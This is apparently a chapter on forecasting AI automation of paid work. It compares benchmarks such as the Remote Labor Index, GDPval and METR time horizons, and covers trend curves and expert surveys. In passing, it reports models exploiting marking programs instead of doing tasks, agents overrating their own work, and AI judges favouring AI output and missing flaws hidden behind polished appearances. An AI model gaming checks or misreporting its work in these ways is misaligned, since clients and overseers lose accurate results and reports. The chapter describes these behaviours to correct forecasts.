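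GDPval's writers also supplied a lot of context. Graders rated 89 per cent of the published requests as well specified. GPT-5 did worse in a separate experiment that cut the requests to 42 per cent of their length by removing hints such as where in a file to find the data. The index's briefs also provide some of this context, because they came from the freelancers who had done the jobs and knew what someone would need. In both tests, somebody had already worked out what the job was, and the AI system could not ask the client questions.

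The last possible explanation for the gap is that the two tests use different standards. GDPval graders choose which of two documents they prefer, while the index's reviewers judge whether a client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The index's standard seems stricter, but that can't explain most of the gap, because graders found most of GPT-5's losing work in GDPval acceptable. An empty file, by contrast, would fail under either standard. A clearer answer would require the same graders to judge both sets of tasks by one standard.

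### Automated judges

Human judging is slow and expensive, so test-makers would like an AI system to do it. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built an agent that opened both deliverables in the proper applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the agent's threshold so that it passed about 3 per cent of the work of four older systems, in line with the human judges' rate of 3.3 per cent, and then ran it on two newer models.

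| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even on the most favourable assumption, that the judge passed everything people accepted, it must also have passed about 12 of every 100 deliverables that people rejected to give GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent. For the older systems, it had passed at most three or four of every 100 rejected deliverables. The rate at which it wrongly passed work had therefore more than tripled, and calibrating it on old models could not have revealed that. Dividing the judge's scores by a fixed number would not correct them either, because the judge overestimated GPT-5.5 by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8 by a factor of 2.3.

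One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why an AI judge can miss flaws in AI work. The job included a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, rendered from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, misshapen 3D model. A reviewer has to open the model to notice the problem, and current agents are weak at operating 3D software. The Center argues that an AI judge therefore shares the limitations of the AI workers it grades. If newer models improve the appearance of their work before its substance, automated judges will tend to overstate progress.

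The judge's ranking of the models still closely matched the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A forecaster can therefore use such a judge to see which model is better, but not to decide whether an automation rate will pass 15 per cent by a given date.

OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5, agrees with human experts 66 per cent of the time, while two human experts agree with each other 71 per cent of the time. Random guessing would produce agreement of around 50 per cent, so the five-point gap is larger than it looks. The grader was also less reliable on the work of OpenAI's own strongest models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own output. Patwardhan and colleagues say that it is no substitute for expert graders, so it matters whether a new GDPval score came from experts or from the automated grader.

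### Scaffolds and budgets

A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a working routine. Patwardhan and colleagues improved GPT-5's results without changing the model. They instructed it to turn its documents into images and check them before submitting, let it download files, and had it produce four versions, from which another copy of GPT-5 chose the best. Black squares had spoiled more than half of its PDF files before these changes and none afterwards. The share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 per cent. The researchers credit the new instructions with raising the win rate by five percentage points.

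The testing conditions for the Remote Labor Index changed substantially between its launch and July 2026. At launch, agents ran in general-purpose scaffolds with a limit of $30 per project. By July, the Center for AI Safety was using the AI companies' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, and had given agents the ability to click and type in over 30 professional applications. Agents could work on each project for up to 24 hours and had a powerful graphics processor when the job needed one. The spending limit was $50 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text.

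The July set-up also included a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for revision until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The Center reports that this improved results, because agents tend to overrate their own work. It plans to study the effect of budgets later. The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent reflects both better models and a better set-up, and the contribution of each is unknown. The July results for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are easier to compare because both models had the same budget.

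A forecast should include gains from better scaffolds, because a client in 2026 can use those scaffolds too. But adding a critic to a system that lacked one raises scores only once, so a forecaster who treats the whole rise as steady progress in models will predict too much. A forecast that starts from a score achieved with a poor scaffold will be too low. GPT-5 passed four projects in the index when it worked through typed commands, but only two when it used a mouse and screen.

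The $150 limit per project is also uncomfortably close to the median freelancer's price of $200, though the automation rate does not include cost.

### Leaked problems and wrong answer keys

Automatically marked tests avoid disputes between judges but have other faults. SWE-bench Verified, for example, takes its problems from open-source Python programs and checks each repair by running software tests. Fable 5 had reached 95.0 per cent on it by June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog.

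OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when it published an audit and declared that the scores no longer measured coding ability. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This is hard to prevent because the repairs are in public code repositories. OpenAI also examined the 138 problems that models most often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs.

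These two findings make the 95 per cent score hard to interpret. About 82 of the 500 problems had faulty tests (59.4 per cent of 138). A model that scores 95 per cent fails only 25 problems, so it must have passed at least 57 of those 82. It may have written those repairs in exactly the form the tests required by chance, or it may have remembered the original repairs. Either way, the last ten points or so of its score are weak evidence of how well it would fix a fault in a company's private code.

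Leaks into training data raise scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two errors don't cancel predictably. Faulty tests hold scores down while models haven't seen the problems in training, and a forecaster may mistake the resulting plateau for a limit of the technology. When later models have seen the solutions in training, scores start to rise again without a matching gain in ability.

The other two tests are better protected. Mazeika and colleagues published ten of their 240 projects and keep the rest private. They say that scores come from the private projects, but the published scores are fractions of 240, so the ten public projects seem to count as well. Memorising all ten could raise a model's score by at most 4.2 percentage points. That would have been a large gain in October 2025, when the record was 2.5 per cent, but it matters much less now. Anyone training a model has had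 access to GDPval's 220 published requests since 2025, so later scores on them deserve more suspicion than the first ones.

### Checks before using a score

The question in the previous section was whether an AI system will match the freelancer on at least 50 of 100 logo, brochure and packaging jobs. A forecaster in November 2026 should check several things before starting from the 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index.

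1. How old is the score, and which system does it belong to? Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, a reference page on the benchmark, puts current scores in the low single digits, which was true when Opus 4.6 held the record. She also needs to confirm that Fable 5.2 or a successor will be on public sale by her deadline.

2. Does the test contain her kind of work? The index covers 23 categories, and logos are among the jobs that AI systems do best, so 41 per cent is probably too low for them. A score for logos alone would be more relevant but also much noisier. With 240 projects in 23 categories, a typical category has about ten. Five passes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24 to 76 per cent.

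3. Who was the human competitor? Freelancers chose which samples to sell to the index, and the researchers removed unsuitable ones. Her question uses jobs drawn at random, including the freelancers' bad days, so matching them should be somewhat easier.

4. Who judged, and did they know which work came from a machine? Reviewers for the index knew, while the designers in her question will not. If people mark down work because a machine made it, her designers will be more generous. An automated judge would be a reason to discard the level of the score and keep only the ranking.

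5. What did the system have to work with? She should find out the scaffold, the time limit and the budget behind the 41.3 per cent. Her own rules allow one attempt and no human help, and it isn't clear whether a second agent that sends work back for revision breaks the first of these. The author of the question has to decide.

6. Could the system have seen the tasks, and has anyone checked the answer key? For the index the first risk is small, as most projects are private, and audits of the passes matter more. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every deliverable marked as successful at launch, when there were only a handful. With 99 passes, that job is much bigger.

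She might therefore start with an estimate somewhat above 41 per cent, with a range of perhaps 35 to 65 per cent. This range is wide, but unlike the published figure, it applies to the jobs in her question.

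## Extrapolating a trend in test results

A forecaster whose question closes at the end of 2027 can't use the November 2026 record on the Remote Labor Index, 41.3 per cent, as her forecast, because AI systems will improve in the meantime. Forecasters usually estimate the improvement by fitting a curve to past scores and extending it. The result depends heavily on the kind of curve and on the scores they fit it to.

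### Three curves through two points

The record on the index was 2.5 per cent at its launch in October 2025 and 15.8 per cent about eight months later. A straight line, an exponential curve and a logistic curve can all pass exactly through these two points, but they diverge widely afterwards.

A straight line adds the same number of percentage points every month. If p₀ is the first score and t is the number of months since then,

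p = p₀ + bt.

The score rose 13.3 points in eight months, so the slope b is about 1.66 points per month. Twelve months after the second score, the line reaches 15.8 + 12 × 1.66, or about 36 per cent.

An exponential curve multiplies the score by the same factor every month:

p = p₀e^(kt).

Here k is ln(15.8/2.5)/8, or about 0.23, and the doubling time, ln 2/k, is three months. The curve passes 100 per cent about eight months after the 15.8 per cent score and reaches 251 per cent after twelve. No system can complete more than 100 per cent of the projects, so an exponential curve fitted to a percentage is only useful while scores are low.

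A logistic curve is S-shaped. It looks exponential at first, climbs fastest in the middle and flattens as it nears a ceiling. It is easiest to handle on the logit scale, which turns it into a straight line:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + kt.

The left side is the logit of p, the natural logarithm of the odds of passing. Fifty per cent has a logit of 0, 90 per cent a logit of 2.2 and 10 per cent a logit of −2.2. The logit scale stretches both ends of the percentage range, so a rise from 95 to 97.5 per cent counts as much as a rise from 2.5 to 5. The index's two scores have logits of −3.66 and −1.67, which is a rise of 0.249 a month. At that rate, the logit rises by another 2.99 over the next twelve months, to 1.31, which converts back to 1/(1 + e^(−1.31)), or about 79 per cent.

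When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1 and the logit is almost the same as ln p, so the exponential and logistic curves nearly coincide. Scores below 16 per cent are therefore little help in predicting where the curve will bend. The formula above also assumes a ceiling of 100 per cent. If no system could succeed on a fifth of the projects, perhaps because reviewers would always prefer the freelancer's work, the forecast from the same two scores would be 67 per cent after twelve months instead of 79.

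The November record allows an early check of all three curves.

| Curve | November 2026, four months on | July 2027, twelve months on |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 22% | 36% |
| Logistic | 34% | 79% |
| Exponential | 40% | 251%, which is impossible |
| Actual record | 41.3% | |

The exponential curve came closest, and the Center for AI Safety now says that the score doubles every three months. As Welingelichte Kringen points out, that pace has to end, since a percentage can't exceed 100. Starting from 41.3 per cent, the score would reach that limit in less than four months.

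The exponential curve's success is also less impressive than it looks. The Center for AI Safety describes the rise to 15.8 per cent as taking "under eight months", which would place that score in June. With five months between the scores instead of four, the exponential curve gives 50 per cent and the logistic 39, so the logistic is closer. The record also depends heavily on one product. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November, one day before the date of the ranking (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A week earlier, the best score among the other systems in that ranking was 21.3 per cent, very near the line's forecast. Records move in jumps, so a smooth curve can look right or wrong depending on the week someone checks it.

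The better argument for the logistic curve is its stability. As the forecaster refits both curves between October 2025 and November 2026, the straight line's forecast for July 2027 rises from 36 to 67 per cent, while the logistic curve's rises only from 79 to 86 per cent.

### Adding the scores in between

A curve fitted to only two points passes through both exactly, so the fit gives no information about its error. The leaderboard that Scale Labs published in July 2026 includes several scores from between October and July, among them 3.75 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.17 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, roughly dates these models to December 2025 and February 2026 in the update log of its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The table shows how the July 2027 projection changes with the scores used.

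| Scores used | Line | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (2.5%) and July 2026 (15.8%) | 36% | 79% | Passes 100% after 8 months |
| All four records, by least squares | 34% | 75% | Passes 100% after 9 months |
| February 2026 (4.17%) and July 2026 (15.8%) | 51% | 94% | Passes 100% after 6 months |
| October 2025 (2.5%) and July 2026 without Fable 5 (8.33%) | 17% | 38% | 51% |

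Using all four records barely changes the result, but only because the last score is so far above the others that it largely determines the slope. The logistic projection falls by half without Fable 5, and rises to 94 per cent if the forecaster starts the trend in February instead of October. A forecaster working in February would have had only the scores from 2.5 to 4.17 per cent. A logistic curve through the first and last of them would have projected about 7 per cent for July, less than half the actual record.

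Sampling error also affects the forecast. The logistic curve gives 56 per cent for July 2027 if Manus's true rate was 5 per cent, the top of its interval, and 94 per cent if it was 1 per cent, the bottom. The slope also includes July's one-time gain from a better scaffold.

### How METR measures a time horizon

One way around the ceiling is to measure something that can grow without limit. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person.

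1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can mark. The current collection, Time Horizon 1.1, has over a hundred, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.
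3. It runs the model, in a suitable scaffold, six times on each task. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model exploited the marking program instead of doing the task.
4. It fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis and the probability of success on the vertical one.
5. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. This is the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

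The curve in the fourth step can be written as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h the time horizon and β the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, p is one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 1. It then has an 80 per cent chance on a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on an eight-hour task. METR finally plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date. A straight line on that plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

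The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program.

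### Twelve months from Claude Opus 4.5

METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January and estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes. It also estimated the doubling time by fitting the trend from different starting years. If the horizon doubles every D days, the projected horizon after twelve months is 320 × 2^(365/D) minutes.

| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | Horizon after twelve months |
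|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

The projections of 19 hours (about two and a half working days) and 92 hours (over two working weeks) differ by a factor of almost five, although they use the same starting value and exponential formula. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated some recent horizons by up to about a quarter. Reducing the starting value by 20 per cent would lower the projections to about 15 and 73 hours, a much smaller difference than the one caused by the choice of starting year.

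METR's next measurements were above the slow trend. In February it added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Two months of growth from 320 minutes would have given about seven hours on the slow trend and nine on the fast one. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. By then the slow trend would have reached about nine hours and the fast one about 16.

METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, however, so no one can use its tests to check the figures of 19 and 92 hours. Finding the 50 per cent point requires tasks that the model often fails. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but weeks later METR (2026) described the larger collection as nearly saturated. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the 50 per cent point lies beyond them, and its position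 on the fitted curve depends on a handful of failures. Finding and timing longer tasks is slow and expensive because people have to do each one.

### Choosing the window

The forecaster's main judgement is how far back to start the trend. A long window includes more models, so the estimate depends less on any one of them, but some are as old as GPT-2 and were built with different methods. A short window reflects current methods but includes fewer models, and people tend to start it where growth seems to speed up, which makes the recent trend look steeper. Forecasters can't choose a window from statistics alone, because the choice depends on whether the causes of the recent growth will last.

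The argument for a return to the slower trend is that the recent pace came from a one-time change in training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first of the reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem in many steps. Their training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. At first, AI companies used only a small share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that share quickly. Once it takes up a large part of the total, the amount it uses can't grow much faster than the total does. If this is right, the fast doubling since 2024 should slow as that limit approaches.

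This argument gives no reliable date for the slowdown. In late 2025 the slowdown seemed to have arrived, since time horizons had doubled only about every seven months between o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Then METR measured Opus 4.5, and the fast trend resumed. A forecast that assumed the slower pace would continue would have been far too low by February 2026.

One reason to keep extrapolating the fast trend is that every later measurement has supported it. Another is that METR, working inside Anthropic, found no evidence of significant obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the work and has no confidence in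 the conclusion.

### Could AI research by AI steepen the trend?

The same assessment is the main evidence for a trend even steeper than the one since 2024. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, a period that is already part of the fast trend since 2024. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

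The estimate rests mostly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI systems caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration by helping Anthropic's researchers. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration.

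Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if AI makes AI research faster, the next models could arrive sooner and make it faster again, so the growth rate itself would rise. They estimate that METR's findings imply a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone. Splitting the twofold speed-up multiplicatively gives about the same number, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026.

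They then made several forecasts of when AI would become a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent rate of improvement in what they call research taste, with no further acceleration, gave July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on the share of research tasks done by AI gave late 2027. Their full model, restricted to the runs that matched the 1.7 estimate, gave February 2027. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

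These forecasts are less independent than they seem. They all rely on evidence from Anthropic, much of it the company's own estimates or METR's reading of its data, so an error in that evidence would affect them all. METR treats the staff's estimates as very weak evidence because employees gave them casually in Slack polls and one person's speed is not the same as the company's. Restricting a model to the runs that match a surprising result also keeps the model's other assumptions, even though the surprise suggests that some of them are wrong. Lifland and colleagues list possible reasons the forecast missed and call that analysis highly preliminary.

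The estimate of twofold acceleration is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. METR adds that its index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the baseline period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Outsiders can't assess most of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

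Much of the acceleration also comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could show one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. A client who wants a brochure can't use an unreleased model, so the public trend matters more for a question that closes in a few months. The internal models, or better ones, will probably be on sale within two or three years.

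If the twofold acceleration carried over to METR's time horizon, the doubling time would fall from 89 days to about 45. Starting from a horizon of 320 minutes, the projection for twelve months later would be about 1,570 hours, or nine months of full-time work. That is 17 times the projection from the 89-day trend, and no existing test could confirm it.

For a forecast of a year or less, the trend since 2024 seems the best central estimate. The forecaster should also give substantial probability to the slower trend, because the share of computing power used for reinforcement learning can't keep growing forever, and to a steeper one. The range should widen with the length of the forecast, because the error from a wrong doubling time compounds.

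### An S-curve in METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a coming slowdown as well as they fit continued exponential growth. They took the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve directly to them:

h = γ/(1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂))),

where d is the model's release date and γ is the ceiling. The steepest point of a logistic curve, its inflection point, comes when the curve is at half its ceiling. Their fit put that point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had found an inflection point far in the future when it tried a similar curve.

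The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison favours the logistic curve because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 20 minutes adds 400 to a sum of squared errors, while mistaking a one-minute horizon for ten minutes adds only 81. On the logarithmic scale, the second mistake is much larger. The logistic curve matched the latest models closely, so its error could be low even if it was badly wrong about the early ones. It also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested it on the same data they had fitted it to. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and they present the slowdown as a plausible alternative instead of a firm prediction.

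Their more interesting argument is about why growth might look exponential when it isn't. They multiply the ability of the basic language model by a factor for its reasoning, and let each follow its own S-curve. In a simplified version with k technologies, the overall ability is

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα),

where x is time, σ is the logistic function and α is the delay between one technology and the next. Early on, every factor is growing exponentially, so with three technologies the product grows at three times the rate of one. Each time a technology matures, its factor flattens and the rate drops by roughly one. After the last one matures, growth stops. Somebody who plotted the results before then could easily mistake a series of separate advances for a single steady trend.

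Ge and colleagues fitted a two-part curve to METR's results, with one part for basic models and one for reasoning. In this fit, progress from basic models was fastest in November 2024, and progress from reasoning would be fastest in June 2026. The projection stayed close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off. On this account, growth continues only if researchers find another advance as important as reasoning, and Ge and colleagues leave others to judge whether they will.

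METR objects to logistic fits in general because nobody has seen the growth of time horizons slow down. The left side of a logistic curve looks exponential, so when all the data lie there, tiny changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. The two estimates of the inflection point illustrate this problem, since one is in the past and the other is far in the future.

Later measurements count heavily against the single S-curve. METR first estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at a little over two hours. The curve was halfway to its ceiling two months earlier, which implies a ceiling of around four hours. Opus 4.5 exceeded that, and METR published its result seven weeks before the paper appeared, but the paper's data didn't include it. METR later measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, three times the implied ceiling. The change from the old tasks to Time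 Horizon 1.1 makes the comparison inexact, but it can't account for a gap of that size.

The two-part version has not been refuted so far, mainly because METR's tests reached their limit in May, just before the curve is projected to level off. Other evidence since July counts against it. The record on the Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8 to 41.3 per cent, and METR found Anthropic's models improving faster than before. Neither result is a time horizon, though, and growth is fastest at the inflection point, so a curve with its inflection point in June 2026 could still rise quickly for a while. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because if growth continues through 2027, its defenders can say that another technology has arrived. To test it, they would have to name the technology and its expected contribution in advance.

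### Why freelance projects have no time horizon

METR's trend may not be a reliable guide to paid work in general. With β at 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have a 58 per cent chance of completing an 11.5-hour task, the median project length in the Remote Labor Index. METR had estimated a 16-hour horizon for Mythos Preview by May 2026, but the best system in the index's July results passed only 15.8 per cent of the projects.

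The Center for AI Safety considered calculating time horizons for the index but decided against it. METR's method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. On the index, pass rates don't fall as human time rises, so there is no sensible task length at which to set a 50 per cent horizon. Suppose a system passes 15.8 per cent of projects at the median length and β is 0.1, so the curve falls very gently. METR's formula then gives a horizon, h, of about two thousandths of a second. If β is −0.1, so the curve rises equally gently, h is about 24,000 years and the system does better on tasks longer than that. The two horizons come from nearly the same results, so neither is a useful measure of the system.

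Time works better as a measure of difficulty in software because long software tasks tend to contain many steps that depend on each other, any of which can go wrong. The length of a freelance job may instead reflect how many drawings a client wants or how slowly a person draws. METR found similar exponential trends in some other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

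A forecaster answering the design question should therefore extrapolate the automation rate, preferably on the logit scale, and use METR's doubling times only for questions about software. The Center for AI Safety says that the relationship between human time and success on the index may change as models improve. If it does, a time horizon for freelance work could become meaningful, but there would be no past data from which to extrapolate a trend.

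## Asking experts, skilled forecasters and AI systems

Curves fitted to the same test scores can give very different forecasts, so a forecaster has to use judgement to choose between them, and she can also draw on other people's. Organisers collect forecasts about AI in four main ways.

| Method | Who answers | How often | What they see first | Reward for accuracy | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
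| AI Impacts' survey | Published AI researchers | 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 | Definitions of each milestone | None | Average of curves fitted to the answers |
| LEAP | Chosen experts, superforecasters and members of the public | About monthly, with a few repeated questions | Background and often a current figure | Yes, where the organisers can score the answer | Medians and pooled distributions |
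| Metaculus | Anyone who signs up | Any time until the question closes | Background, resolution criteria and, after a while, the crowd's forecast | Points, plus prize money in some tournaments | Median that favours recent forecasts |
| Prediction markets | Anyone who stakes money | Continuously | Rules and current price | Profit | The price |

The age of survey answers matters a lot for forecasts a few months ahead. AI Impacts published its 2024 survey in September 2026, at least 20 months after the researchers answered it. If METR's 89-day doubling time is right, the time horizons of leading models doubled about seven times over that period.

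LEAP publishes sooner, but its answers can still be out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. One question asked for the longest time horizon at 80 per cent reliability that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, so most of the progress that experts expected by December had happened before the survey closed.

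People on Metaculus and in prediction markets can respond to news the same day. On Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents roughly means a 30 per cent chance. A trader who believes the chance is 40 per cent expects to gain ten cents a contract, and her buying pushes the price up.

Traders in a prediction market have less incentive to correct a price when the event is years away. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs 30 cents and settles in two years, and a trader thinks the chance is 33 per cent. Her expected gain is 10 per cent, or 4.9 per cent a year, so she would do better with a bond that paid 5 per cent. Unless the exchange pays interest on her stake, she has no reason to correct the price. Prediction markets also cover few subjects, and nobody is likely to run one on packaging design.

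### Fitting curves to researchers' answers

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers from the 2023 round of AI Impacts' survey. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years, and half gave numbers of years for fixed probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's median answers were a 10 per cent chance within 10 years, 30 per cent within 20 and 50 per cent within 40. The second group's were 5 years for a 10 per cent chance, 20 years for 50 per cent and 50 years for 90 per cent.

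Three points don't give a probability for every year, so Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. The probability that the event happens within t years is then

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx,

where k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it in time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. For each respondent, a program finds the k and θ that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the three stated probabilities and the curve.

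The curve easily fits both sets of median answers. With k at 1.5 and θ at 32 years, it gives 11, 26 and 52 per cent for the fixed-years group's three dates. With k still at 1.5 but θ at 17 years, it gives 10, 50 and 88 per cent for the fixed-probabilities group's three dates.

Other answers fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't generally pass through three points. Adamczewski found that the fit was extremely poor in more than 15 per cent of cases, and in some of these the curve matched two points and missed the third. One respondent gave the event a 90 per cent chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98 per cent. Squared error hardly penalises this difference, although the curve cuts the chance of a longer wait from 10 per cent to 0.02 per cent.

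A bigger problem for near-term forecasts from the survey is that the earliest date the fixed-years group was asked about was ten years away, so a probability for the next three years comes entirely from the shape of the fitted curve. The two fits above give three-year probabilities of about 2 per cent for the fixed-years group and 5 per cent for the fixed-probabilities group. A curve with k = 1 and θ = 55 years fits the fixed-years answers only slightly worse, but gives 5 per cent instead of 2.

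The last step is to combine the curves, which Grace and colleagues did by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Averaging the dates instead would have distorted the result, because a few people gave enormous numbers. When the fixed-probabilities group was asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance that machines could do every occupation, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years.

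The mean of the probabilities can depend on a confident minority. If three researchers put the chance of an event at 2, 5 and 65 per cent, the mean is 24 and the median is 5. Adamczewski found throughout the survey that the median starts below the mean and overtakes it in later years. A published mean can therefore make early automation look likelier than a typical researcher thinks it is.

His table compares the published method with his own, which uses medians, curves that pass exactly through all three points, and the answers to both questions together.

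| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, exact curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2110 figure for occupations comes from Adamczewski's reconstruction, and the published figure is 2116. Changing the type of curve made almost no difference to the combined result. Pooling the two questions probably accounts for most of the shift in the middle date, since his method gives nearly the same 50 per cent dates as the published one when he keeps the questions separate. Using medians instead of means mainly narrows the spread of dates. Adamczewski has very little confidence that medians are better, and pooling assumes that the two questions describe the same event, which respondents may not have believed.

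Researchers disagree far more than any of these dates suggests. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1 to 60 per cent for the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048. The published chart shows a much narrower band because it shows the uncertainty in the survey's average, not the disagreement among researchers.

### What each group knows

For its panel of 339 experts, LEAP sought people whom policymakers would consult, such as highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote out their reasons.

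For many quantities, LEAP asks each person for a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert gave 18 per cent as the 50th percentile and 9 per cent as the 25th. Respondents had seen a current figure of 2 per cent. A later version of the research behind that figure gives a range with a midpoint of 4.1 per cent, and a forecaster who had started there might well have answered higher.

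Murphy and colleagues combine these percentiles into a pooled distribution that includes both each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts, each of which accounts for about half of the total variation. Suppose two experts expect 14 and 30 per cent, each with a standard deviation of 8 points. The variance within each forecast is 64, and the variance between them is also 64 because each lies 8 points from their average of 22. The total variance is 128, which gives a standard deviation of 11.3 points. Someone who looked only at the spread of the experts' middle forecasts would get 8 points and be overconfident.

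LEAP's experts know the technology, but few of them know the work being forecast. None of its expert categories consists of people who do that work, such as designers or translators. It seems sensible to ask both AI experts and people who do the work. For the question about logos, brochures and packaging, an AI researcher can judge whether the next model will handle layered design files, and a packaging designer knows which drafts clients send back.

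Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Most of LEAP's superforecasters earned the title by finishing a year of a US intelligence agency's geopolitical forecasting tournament in the top 2 per cent. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead.

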